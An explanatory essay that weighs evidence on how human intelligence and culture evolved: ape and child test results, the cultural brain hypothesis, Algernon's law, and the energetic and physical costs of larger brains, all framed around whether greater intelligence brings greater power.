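To compare humans with other apes on equal terms, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half (*Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, 2007). Some tests concerned the physical world, such as following a reward hidden under moving cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, or reaching for something with a stick. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated way to open a tube. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68 per cent of trials and the orangutans in about 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children succeeded in about 74 per cent and the apes in 33 to 36 per cent.

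A child of that age already has a brain more than twice as large as an adult chimpanzee's. If a bigger brain gave more intelligence of every kind, the children should have outscored the chimpanzees on both sets of tests. Their scores fit better with the idea that humans first develop an unusual ability to learn from others and then use it to acquire many of their other mental abilities.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the apes. One blogger (*Thinking as a Hobby*, 2008) objects that the experimenters spoke to the children, and guesses that the children would have done much worse in silence. But speech might also have helped on the physical tests, where the children had no lead over the chimpanzees. Having to read and copy a member of another species may have disadvantaged the apes more. The children's age also limits what the scores can prove. Adults reason about the physical world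 far better than any chimpanzee, but the experiment cannot show how much of that ability comes from culture and how much from the brain maturing after the age of two.

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without coming to understand it better. Participants had to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes. According to CNRS, the French national research agency, the wheel runs faster with the weights close to the axle and accelerates more if its centre of mass starts high. The participants worked in 14 chains of five. Each person had five attempts and passed on the settings and speeds of the last two to the next person. Each also took a test of understanding by predicting how ten pairs of wheels would compare.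 In five pairs the wheels differed in how far the weights were from the axle, and in the other five in the position of the centre of mass.

The wheels became faster along the chains, but the test scores did not improve. In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, which had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors. People who inherited such a theory tried fewer kinds of setting, so a bad theory could be a handicap.

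The experiment shows that technology can improve without its makers understanding it better. But the task suited blind improvement unusually well, because participants had only four weights to move and each attempt gave an immediate, exact measure of success. The experimenters also supplied the wheel, rail and weights, so participants didn't have to come up with the idea of making a wheel.

### Whether humans were ever as weak as chimpanzees

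In his online book *Better without AI*, the writer and former AI researcher David Chapman uses the cultural account to dispute the argument from human dominance. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains. He thinks the role of intelligence in science and technology is mostly unknown.

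Chapman is right about the industrial revolution, since brains had reached modern size well over a hundred thousand years earlier. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich also give him some support on early technology. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, they say that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that don't learn from one another culturally. A termite mound, for instance, is more elaborate than a human windbreak made of branches.

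But he greatly understates how powerful early humans were. According to Boyd and colleagues, people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and the far south of South America by 13,000. Many large animals died out soon after people reached their part of the world, though researchers still argue about how much the climate contributed. All this happened before farming. Chimpanzees never left tropical Africa, and nobody thinks they caused extinctions on that scale. Still, people had modern-sized brains but only modest power for a long time, so a weaker version of his objection survives.

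Even that version has a logical gap. A trait that stayed the same cannot explain why human power grew in the last ten thousand years, but it can explain why humans gained that power and chimpanzees did not. Chimpanzees had just as much time to accumulate technology, and they still use sticks and stones. Human thumbs haven't changed since the Stone Age either, but people could not have built steam engines without them.

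One plausible reason is that absorbing culture is itself a demanding mental ability. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, at home alongside their baby son. Over nine months she learned to use a spoon and obey spoken instructions, but she never learned to speak. The boy began to imitate her barks. One chimpanzee is a small sample, but her case fits Herrmann and colleagues' results. Surrounding an ape with human culture does not give it human powers. Intelligence includes the ability to learn, so the apes' difficulty in learning from others is itself a difference in intelligence.

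Somebody also has to produce the ideas that others copy. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a model that if everyone only copied, nobody would keep up with a changing environment. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes individual creativity and selective imitation as forces that drive cultural evolution. Many people applying fairly weak intelligence over many generations can produce something no genius could invent alone.

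There may also be a minimum level of ability below which this process never starts. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a model of populations that differ in how much information their members can hold about their surroundings. Copying took hold only at intermediate capacities, because members who could hold very little behaved too unreliably to be worth copying, and those who could hold a great deal had little need to copy. Humans seem to be an exception, since they are very capable and still copy constantly. The paper suggests that this is partly because humans keep changing their environment and so never run out of things to learn.

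### How culture could have enlarged the brain

Brains and culture may also have driven each other's growth. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a computer simulation to find out when this would happen. They assumed that larger brains have biological drawbacks but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps their owners survive or reproduce. The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals, who at first learn only by themselves. Each has a brain of size b and an amount of knowledge a, which cannot exceed b. Every generation goes through four stages.

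1. **Birth.** A group whose members know more can support a larger population, and within it the more knowledgeable individuals tend to have more offspring. The young inherit their parent's brain size and learning habits, with occasional mutations, but none of the knowledge.
2. **Learning.** An individual who learns alone gains an amount that depends on brain size. One who copies a parent gains, on average, a fixed fraction of what the parent knows, though luck can make it more or less. The young may then have another round of learning, either alone or from other knowledgeable adults.
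3. **Migration.** One individual in ten moves to another group.
4. **Survival.** Each individual dies before reproducing with probability d = (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b), where λ is a measure of how much knowledge helps survival.

In the model, a larger brain is an advantage only if there is more knowledge to put in it. An individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If λ is 1, filling that brain with knowledge reduces the risk to about 9 per cent. If everyone in a group has a full brain of size 50, a mutation might give one individual a brain of size 60. If that individual can find enough knowledge to fill the extra space, its risk of dying is about 13 per cent, but the extra knowledge may bring enough additional offspring to make up for this. If it can learn only as much as everyone else, its risk is about 16 per cent, and it has no additional offspring to compensate.

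Copying can supply that knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues describe a sequence in which brains first grow because they help individuals learn alone. Once individuals have discovered enough, copying them becomes worthwhile. Larger groups then build up more knowledge, which favours still larger brains, longer childhoods and better judgement about whom to copy. This runaway growth happens only under narrow conditions, where copying is accurate and knowledge brings large benefits. If the most knowledgeable individuals have nearly all the offspring, brains grow quickly at first, but the group loses the variety that copiers need and is more likely to die out.

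The simulation shows that brains and culture could have driven each other's growth, given its assumptions, but not that they did. Its results match patterns among primates, in which species with larger brains tend to have larger groups, longer childhoods and more learning from others. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* lists similar evidence for whales and dolphins. However, these patterns were already known, so matching them is a weaker test than predicting something new. The simulation also does not fit neatly with the fossil record, because stone tools appeared long before brains began to grow much, and knowledge accumulated fastest after brains had stopped growing. Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that the second mismatch arose because division of labour and schooling allowed knowledge to keep growing once the difficulty of giving birth limited the size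 of the head.

Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue instead that hunter-gatherer social life came first, and that the mental abilities behind culture, such as accurate copying and teaching, evolved as adaptations to it. Hunter-gatherers live in small camps, often with people who are not relatives, and move frequently between them, so good ideas can spread widely. If Migliano and Vinicius are right, a species could have had brains as good as ours and remained weak because its members rarely met strangers. Finding genes that improve learning or language would not settle which of these accounts is right, because selection would have favoured such genes under all of them.

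### What each account implies about intelligence and power

The cognitive niche account gives the argument from human dominance the support it needs, since better reasoning leads directly to better traps and plans. But it attributes human success to people thinking faster than other species evolve. An armadillo cannot redesign its burrow when it hears a vine twirling. People can change their plans as soon as they see what an opponent is doing, so a more intelligent being would not have this advantage over them. It would have to out-think opponents who were also thinking, which is harder.

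If the cultural niche account is right, a very intelligent newcomer would gain much less from its intelligence alone. It would be in the position of Franklin's crew until it learned what others knew, though a machine might learn it far faster than a person.

The evidence for the cultural account comes largely from technologies that people can test easily and often, such as bows, boats and recipes. It applies less well to some of the most powerful technologies of the last century. Nobody could have invented the atomic bomb by copying the most successful bomb-maker and altering a few details. Physicists had to work out that a chain reaction was possible before anyone could build the bomb. They relied on mathematics and measurements from earlier generations, but these would have been useless to people who couldn't reason with them.

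Henrich's equation suggests that intelligence could matter a great deal even if culture is the main source of human power. More intelligent learners should make fewer mistakes when they copy, which lowers α. In a population of 1,000, skill declines from one generation to the next if α is eight times β, and rises if it is seven times β. A modest improvement in learning could therefore decide whether a species accumulates technology or keeps losing it. If human ancestors crossed that threshold and the ancestors of chimpanzees did not, a small difference in ability could have produced an enormous difference in power. An equal improvement today would speed up accumulation that is already happening, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to how much power it would bring.

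## What follows if evolution did not select for more intelligence

In the nineteenth century, the puzzle about intelligence and evolution was instead why early humans had better brains than they seemed to need.

### Brains better than their owners needed

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to doubt that it could explain the human mind. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he argued that selection can improve an animal only far enough to survive against its rivals, and that it cannot prepare an organ for a future use. Yet prehistoric people and living foragers had almost as much room in their skulls as Europeans. Wallace put the foragers' average at no less than five-sixths of the European one, but he thought a good mathematician outdid people who counted only to three or five by more than a thousand to one.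 In his view, a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for foraging. He concluded that selection could not have produced the rest, and that some power with foresight must have. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, reports that this conclusion deeply disturbed Darwin, and that biologists still speak of "Wallace's Problem".

Wallace underestimated how much intelligence foraging requires. He shared many of the racial prejudices of his time, and he claimed that some foraging peoples hunted with no more forethought than wolves or jaguars. But someone with a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's could not have learned to sew an Inuit parka, let alone designed one. Part of his puzzle remains, because people can do algebra even though it did not help their Stone Age ancestors leave more children. The usual answer is that selection favoured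 a general ability to learn and reason, which people applied to mathematics much later. If that is right, intelligence can be far more valuable than it was in the uses for which it evolved.

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) approached the puzzle with a story about Henry Ford. Ford supposedly sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins, on which the front wheels pivot, always had years of life left, so Ford ordered worse kingpins. Humphrey thought nature was at least as economical as Ford, with no tolerance for "needless extravagance".

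Apes seemed to be an exception to this rule. Humphrey had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, and they appeared to lead simpler lives than any other animal in the forest. But apes solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories, and he could not see what practical use they had for this ability. Chimpanzees learn to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying, and beyond a certain point extra cleverness would not help them do it better.

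Humphrey's solution was that the hardest problems an ape faces come from other apes. A rival in the same group is also intelligent and changes its plans in response, so a level of cunning that wins today will be average once it has spread. Humphrey called this a ratchet. He expected it to stop when settling disputes took more time than the animals could spare, since an animal that socialises all morning must be twice as productive in the afternoon. He admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal and that some of it fit his theory poorly. Wolves seem less intelligent than their complicated societies would suggest, and orang-utans seem intelligent even though they don't live in complicated societies.

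### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from missing selection reverses Wallace's question but keeps Humphrey's picture of nature as a careful economist.

1. If greater intelligence were greatly useful, more intelligent people would have left more descendants.
2. Evolution had the heritable variation and the time it needed to turn that advantage into a much more intelligent population.
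3. People are not much more intelligent than they were, and most are far below the most intelligent people alive.
4. Therefore greater intelligence is not greatly useful.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

The absence of cleverer people can also support a nearly opposite conclusion. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019) describes a common objection to research on drugs that improve thinking. The objection is that better thinking is an advantage, so evolution has already optimised the brain for it, and simple changes to brain chemistry are unlikely to improve it further. It concludes that more intelligence is hard to get, whereas the argument from missing selection assumes that more was easy to get and concludes that it isn't useful. The absence of cleverer people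 is evidence that at least one of these conclusions is right, but it can't show which.

The first premise also equates being useful with leaving more descendants, but the two differed for the woman with the better net. A small calculation shows that they can differ even when all the benefits of intelligence go to its owner.

### Where selection stops

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let x be the intelligence that a person has above some ancestral level, and suppose that fitness is

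1 + 0.10x − 0.05x².

Each unit of intelligence, x, adds the same benefit, 0.10. The harm grows with the square of x, so the second unit adds three times as much harm as the first. Selection favours more intelligence as long as the slope of benefit minus harm, 0.10 − 0.10x, is positive, so it stops at x = 1. Suppose a group's power is e^x, so that each added unit multiplies power by about 2.72. The table compares this case with one in which the harm is half as large at each value of x.

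| Added intelligence, x | Fitness, cost term 0.05 | Fitness, cost term 0.025 | Power of a group at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | **1.05** | 1.075 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.00 | **1.100** | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.075 | 20.1 |

With the higher penalty for intelligence, a group at x = 2 would be 2.7 times as powerful as one at x = 1. Such a group never forms, because a person with x = 2 leaves 1.00 descendants for every 1.05 that the neighbours leave. With the lower penalty, intelligence is equally useful, but selection raises the population to x = 2.

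If the benefit per unit is b and the cost term is c, selection stops at x = b/2c. The stopping point therefore depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost. If both were ten times larger, at 1.00 and 0.50, selection would still stop at x = 1. Someone who knew only where evolution had stopped could not tell whether intelligence had been slightly or enormously useful, which is a serious problem for an argument that tries to infer its usefulness from the stopping point.

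The example assumes, by using e^x, that power keeps growing with intelligence. A curve that flattened out at x = 1 would have fitted the same fitness figures, so the end of selection is compatible with either curve.

The economist David Friedman, in *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, also weighs benefits against drawbacks, and adds that the benefit of an ability depends on how many others have it. An eighteen-foot giraffe among twelve-foot giraffes has the high leaves to itself. As tall giraffes become common, the advantage shrinks until the extra leaves only just make up for the burden of the longer neck, and every height that remains does equally well. Friedman thinks that clever and ordinary people may coexist for the same reason. He also suggests that a brain built for very high performance might go wrong more often, like a sports car that is often in the repair shop. He offers no measurements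 for either idea, but both explain how people could vary widely in intelligence without the cleverest replacing everyone else.

### Algernon's law

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He reasoned that if a simple mutation could make people much smarter, it would already have occurred and spread, unless its side effects outweighed the gain. The rule is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose intelligence surgeons greatly raise, but only temporarily.

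The law covers only simple, major changes. A complicated change may never have arisen by chance, and Yudkowsky allowed that average intelligence might still be rising slowly. A net evolutionary disadvantage also need not be bad for the person who has it. Yudkowsky suggested that diverting brain cells to one ability at the expense of others could produce a prodigy. In the ancestral environment, exceptional skill at chess would not have made up for being worse at escaping predators, but a modern chess player might happily accept that trade.

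In a later mailing-list message, *Re: improvement via evolution* (2002), Yudkowsky restricted the law further. He said it applies only to changes that a single mutation could easily make or that an obvious series of small steps could reach, and only if this has been possible for a very long time. He had already written in the original essay that the law "isn't absolute", and he wanted people to use it to find enhancements that avoid it.

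How often a change has been exposed to selection depends on how many different mutations can produce it. A newborn carries roughly 70 new mutations, and the human genome allows about nine billion different single-letter changes. If 10,000 children were born in each generation, a rough figure for the long-run breeding population of human ancestors, any particular single-letter change would turn up once in about 13,000 generations, and it would usually disappear by chance even if it was beneficial. But if a thousand different mutations could each produce the same effect, one of them would turn up about every 13 generations. Yudkowsky's reasoning is therefore fairly safe for a change like "make this part of the brain grow a little longer", which many mutations could probably produce, but much less safe for an improvement that depends on one exact mutation.

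Even where Algernon's law holds, it does little to support the argument that, because evolution did not select for more intelligence, more intelligence would not bring more power. The law assumes that intelligence has benefits and explains the lack of selection by a hidden drawback. Under the law, a cleverer person could still be more powerful.

### Three ways to leave an improvement unmade

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turn similar reasoning into a question for anyone who proposes to improve the human body or mind: if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare evolution to a great engineer whose work a clumsy amateur should hesitate to alter, and then look for the places where the comparison fails. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom,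 Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates the analysis and sorts the acceptable answers into altered trade-offs, values that differ from fitness, and limits on what evolution can do.

A trade-off may have changed since people were hunter-gatherers. Bostrom and colleagues use attention as an example. A forager who concentrated on one object for hours might not have noticed a predator or an enemy, so being easily distracted was useful. An office worker has no predators to watch for and loses hours to distraction. Similarly, a child born with more of the brain devoted to symbols and less to smells and landmarks might have struggled on the savannah but do very well at a university. Plentiful food also makes the brain's energy needs less of a burden. Such changes would have lowered fitness in the past, but that doesn't mean they would be useless now.

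Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. Sleep does more than save energy, and researchers don't fully understand its other functions, so nobody can be confident that people now need less sleep than their ancestors did.

An improvement may also serve a person's aims without serving fitness. Yudkowsky's original essay gives boredom and burnout as an example. He would have liked to work on a single task for the rest of his life without tiring of it, but there was no selection pressure for that ability. Somebody with limitless concentration might prove more theorems and raise fewer children. This possibility contradicts the first premise of the argument from missing selection, but it is easy to misuse as an excuse. Bostrom and colleagues therefore require anyone who uses it to explain how the change would lower fitness, and to be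 willing to live with that effect. An effect that nobody has identified might be a slow disease.

The remaining possibility is that evolution could not make the improvement, or had not made it yet. No animal can grow a silicon chip, even if a chip in the brain would help it think. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that this explanation works only if evolution also had no other way to get the same result. If extra neurons could do the chip's job, the question becomes why evolution didn't add them.

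mariven, in *What is Algernon’s Law?*, gives iodised salt as an example of an improvement beyond evolution's reach, and JanBrauner cites iodine and coffee as improvements that have worked. Iodine is a weak example. A child who lacks it may grow up with a damaged brain, and supplements prevent the damage, but they don't take a well-nourished child beyond the normal healthy range, which is what Bostrom and colleagues mean by enhancement. Coffee can do so for a few hours, at some cost in sleep. Neither shows that a large and lasting gain in intelligence is easy to achieve.

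Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change does harm although a larger one would help. The appendix may be an example. Having no appendix would prevent appendicitis, but a smaller one becomes infected more easily, so selection works against the gradual shrinking that would remove it. Evolution might be unable to reach a better brain design for the same reason, if the design needed five genetic changes and the first two did harm on their own. An engineer could make all five at once. But nobody has found such a design, so for intelligence this explanation is still a guess.

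Competition within a species can also trap it. Peahens prefer males with enormous tails, so a peacock with a modest tail has little chance of mating, even though there would probably be more peafowl if every male had a modest tail. Humphrey's ratchet could have had a similar effect on people, if each person needed more cunning just to keep up with others. Selection might then have made people much more intelligent while giving them little power over anything except one another.

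Finally, evolution may not have had enough time. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or about 250,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. They describe the mutation as recessive, which means it has an effect only in people who inherit it from both parents, but the figure is correct only for a mutation that has its effect with a single copy. A recessive one would need about ten million generations. If a single copy raised fitness by 1 per cent, 920 generations would be enough. Lack of time therefore explains the absence of small advantages better than the absence of large ones.

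### How far the absence should change someone's mind

Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking evolution's chains*, reject the comparison of evolution with a great engineer and emphasise the constraints on what unassisted evolution can do. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their method involves looking for those constraints, and that if they have overestimated how good evolution's work is, the only harm is some unnecessary caution about new treatments.

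This is a reasonable defence of a safety rule, but it does not apply to the argument from missing selection. That argument treats the absence of an improvement as evidence that there was none to find, which is justified only if evolution was good at finding improvements. Overestimating evolution then leads to a false conclusion about intelligence, which is worse than an unnecessary warning about a drug.

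When a missing trait has several plausible explanations, Bostrom and colleagues advise working out what each would imply and weighting each by its probability. The same can be done for intelligence, again with invented numbers. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that intelligence well above today's average would bring much more power. If she is wrong, she thinks there was a 95 per cent chance that evolution would leave people about as intelligent as they are. If she is right, the chance depends on whether evolution could have selected for more intelligence. It could have if extra power would have led to more descendants, and if heritable changes could have supplied the intelligence in time and without much harm. She gives a 10 per cent chance that people would have stayed as they are if both conditions held, and a 90 per cent chance if either failed.

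Her starting odds are 4 to 1 that intelligence is powerful. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she multiplies those odds by the chance of the observation if intelligence is powerful, divided by its chance if intelligence is not. If she is certain that the way to greater intelligence was open to evolution, the new odds are 4 × 0.10/0.95, or about 0.42, and her confidence drops from 80 to 30 per cent. If she is certain that it was blocked, the new odds are 4 × 0.90/0.95, or about 3.8, and her confidence falls only to 79 per cent.

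More realistically, she is unsure whether the way was open. Suppose she starts with a 30 per cent chance that it was, whether or not intelligence is powerful. If intelligence is powerful, the chance of the observation is then 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.66, and her confidence that it is powerful falls only to 74 per cent. Her confidence that the way was open falls much further, from 30 per cent to 11 per cent. Because she started out fairly sure that intelligence is powerful, the absence of cleverer people mainly makes her more confident that something stood in evolution's way.

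Evidence about the obstacles to greater intelligence can therefore matter more than the fact that it did not evolve. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig think that human brains have reached a "sweet spot" beyond which more intelligence would involve major trade-offs, according to io9's *Why our minds have probably evolved as far as they can go*. If they are right, there were obstacles, and her confidence that intelligence is powerful should stay close to 79 per cent. If the argument from savants instead persuaded her that there was a 90 per cent chance that no such obstacles existed, her confidence would fall to 43 per cent.

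The reason people did not become cleverer also matters. One possible reason, which Bostrom and colleagues also mention, is the difficulty of giving birth to babies with larger heads. That would imply nothing about how powerful a cleverer person would be, and a machine would not face the same limit. The woman should lower her confidence more if people stopped becoming cleverer because cleverness no longer helped with any problem they had, as Humphrey supposed of practical tasks. But those problems were finding food, avoiding danger and dealing with neighbours, so selection in a foraging band could not show what a much more intelligent person would do with a laboratory.

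## What a more capable brain costs

Evolution could make a brain more capable by enlarging it or by improving how it works at the same size. Biologists know a good deal about the drawbacks of a larger brain, which needs more food, makes birth more dangerous and lengthens childhood. They know much less about the drawbacks of a brain that works better at the same size. Those drawbacks matter more for explaining why most people are not as clever as the cleverest, because the two groups differ little in brain size.

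### Fuel

The human brain uses a fifth to a quarter of an adult's resting energy, which is at least 300 kilocalories a day for someone who burns 1,500 at rest. This share is unusually high. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives figures of 3–4 per cent for most mammals and about 8 per cent for monkeys and apes. Concentrating hard raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 per cent, so the brain needs nearly as much energy at rest as it does during hard thought. It also receives 15 per cent of the blood that the heart pumps, according to *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012).

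The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in childhood than in adulthood. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined two kinds of brain scan to calculate how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, it takes up at each age. At birth the amount is equivalent to 52.5 per cent of a boy's resting energy use and 59.8 per cent of a girl's. The share peaks at about two-thirds around the age of four or five. At that age the brain accounts for about 43 per cent of a child's total daily energy needs, including the energy for physical activity.

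Older estimates showed the opposite pattern, falling from 87 per cent at birth to 44 per cent at age five. The newer figures are more trustworthy because they come from measurements of the brain's glucose use. They may still be somewhat too high, since a young brain turns some of its glucose into new tissue instead of burning it.

How human ancestors found the energy for a larger brain is less certain. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out that humans use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of their size, so some other organ must have come to use less. They proposed the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is only about 60 per cent as heavy in humans as expected. According to their expensive-tissue hypothesis, richer food allowed a smaller gut, and the energy saved went to the brain.

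A comparison of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, by Navarrete and colleagues contradicted them. According to *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, or smaller versions of any other organ that uses a lot of energy, but they did tend to carry less fat. Humans don't fit that pattern, since they have both large brains and plenty of fat. Humans may instead have evolved to use more energy overall. The anthropologist Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that humans burn about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, after adjusting for body size, which is more than enough to run a brain.

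### Birth

The traditional explanation for difficult human births is the obstetrical dilemma. Upright walking favours a narrow pelvis, but a large-headed baby needs a wide birth canal. Mothers supposedly adapted by giving birth at an earlier stage of the baby's development, which would explain why human babies are so helpless. A newborn human's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent for a chimpanzee's.

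Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) disputed most of this in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* ("altriciality" means helplessness at birth). Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight, and a newborn human's brain is 47 per cent larger than a newborn gorilla's. A baby born with 40 per cent of its adult brain size would need a birth canal about 3 centimetres wider, and some women already have one that wide. Wider hips also did not seem to make walking harder. In a study of 15 men and women, hip width explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in the leverage that the hip muscles must work against.

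One hypothesis is that the mother's metabolism limits how long pregnancy can last. Over long periods, people can use energy at only about 2 to 2.5 times their basal rate, the rate at complete rest. A pregnant woman reaches twice her basal rate by the sixth month and stays there, while the fetus's energy needs keep growing exponentially. One more month would probably require more than she could supply. After birth the baby grows more slowly, so she can keep feeding it.

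The margin in this calculation is narrow. Dunsworth and colleagues estimate that carrying a baby until it was as developed as a newborn chimpanzee would push the mother above 2.1 times her basal rate, which could still be within their range for the ceiling. The metabolic account also doesn't explain the tight fit at birth. If women could walk equally well with a wider pelvis, selection should have widened it, because that would have saved many mothers' lives. The researchers suggest several possible reasons why it didn't, including that a wider pelvis might let the internal organs sag or put more strain on the knees.

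Later research has made sagging pelvic organs a plausible reason that women's hips did not become wider. In 2015, Anna Warrener and colleagues again found that wider hips did not increase the energy used in walking or running. A 2025 genetic study of about 31,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, linked wider birth canals to fewer obstructed births but more disorders of the pelvic floor, the muscles that hold the pelvic organs up. *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, a 2023 paper by a group of specialists, defended the older theory while broadening it beyond the energy used in walking. The width of the pelvis therefore does seem to involve a trade-off, but researchers still disagree about whether this trade-off or the mother's metabolism determines when birth happens.

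Neither limit directly caps the size of the adult brain, because more than 70 per cent of its growth comes after birth. Evolution could have produced larger adult brains by extending brain growth in childhood. Difficult births are therefore a weaker explanation than they first appear for why human brains stopped evolving to be larger, although a larger adult brain probably does need a somewhat larger brain at birth.

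### A long childhood

Growing a brain for longer also seems to slow the body's growth. Kuzawa and colleagues found that children put on weight most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most glucose, and faster again as the brain's demand falls. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) concludes that humans evolved to grow slowly in those years to free fuel for the brain. The timing matches closely, but this is a correlation across ages, and brain and body could simply follow separate timetables. *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* gives a general reason to expect them to compete, arguing that an organism's energy is limited, so whatever it uses for one function is unavailable for another.

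Slow growth lowers fitness because a child may die before having children of its own. If 1 per cent of adolescents die each year, delaying the first birth by five years means about 5 per cent more of them die before reaching it. Slow growth also means parents have to feed several dependent children at once. In forager societies, children usually eat more than they produce until their late teens, whereas a young chimpanzee finds most of its own food after weaning, at around five.

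Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) argue that humans could sustain a long childhood because men do much to support mothers and children, and because human foragers die at lower rates than chimpanzees do. They describe their evidence for the lower death rates as only suggestive. Whether the lower death rates came first matters, because a long childhood benefits only people who are likely to live long enough to use what they learned.

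The brain's energy needs alone might be enough to produce a human-like childhood. *A model for brain life history evolution* mathematically models individuals who use skills to obtain energy, and whose brains need energy to learn and maintain those skills. Their only social interaction is, at most, care from their mothers, yet they evolve the main stages of human life and adult brains and bodies the size of ancient humans'. In the model, selection favours a large brain when food is hard to get without great skill. In that case, a long childhood is partly a burden imposed by the brain and partly the time in which the brain builds the skills that make it useful, so not all of it is a loss.

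### Wires and noise

Even with unlimited food, a brain would face physical limits. Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons, which must be thicker to carry signals faster. In axons with an insulating sheath, speed rises in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes twice the diameter and four times the volume. In bare axons, speed rises only with the square root of diameter, so doubling it takes four times the diameter and sixteen times the volume.

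Suppose a brain doubles in volume while keeping its shape, and has twice as many neurons, each with as many connections as before. Distances grow by 26 per cent, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. For signals to arrive as quickly as before, insulated fibres must become 26 per cent thicker as well as 26 per cent longer, so each takes up twice the space. With twice as many fibres, the wiring needs four times its old volume in a brain that has only doubled. The larger brain must therefore have slower signals or fewer long-distance connections.

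Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that mammals with larger brains devote proportionally more space to wiring. White matter, which consists mostly of long fibres, grows as the 1.23 power of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. A brain with twice as much grey matter therefore has about 2.3 times as much white matter.

Thinner fibres would save space, but they are noisy. An axon carries a signal by opening protein channels in its membrane, which sometimes also open at random. A single stray opening can set off a false signal in a very thin fibre, though not in a thick one. Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated in 2005 that false signals become too frequent below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres. The thinnest axons in the cerebral cortex are already about that size.

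The physics is well understood, and it makes increasing a brain's size an inefficient way to gain ability. There is no absolute limit just above human size, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours. But we can't tell from the physics how close the human brain is to the best possible arrangement of its parts.

### Flies that learned faster

Breeding experiments can reveal drawbacks of a more capable brain that are unrelated to its size. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) selected flies for learning over 51 generations. Each generation could lay eggs on two media, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple. One of them also contained bitter quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later, the researchers offered fresh media without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid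 on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations so that an inborn preference for one fruit would not help.

The ancestral flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within about two dozen generations the selected flies all learned well. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that they learned faster than unselected flies and still remembered after three hours, when the others had lost most of their memory within an hour. They were also better at learning to avoid a smell that came with violent shaking, so the improvement extended beyond fruit. Learning to avoid unpleasant things is still far from general intelligence, however.

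The good learners competed less well as larvae when food was short. The experimenters put eggs from each population in separate vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain and too little food for all the larvae. Unselected flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, but good learners made up only about 55 per cent in theirs. The good learners also aged faster. Females lived 15 per cent shorter lives than the unselected flies, and males 10 per cent shorter.

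The trade-off also appeared when researchers bred flies for survival instead of learning. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent worse when young. Flies bred to survive on poor food also became worse learners, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008). Because the trade-off appears whichever trait is selected, it is unlikely to be an accident of one breeding programme.

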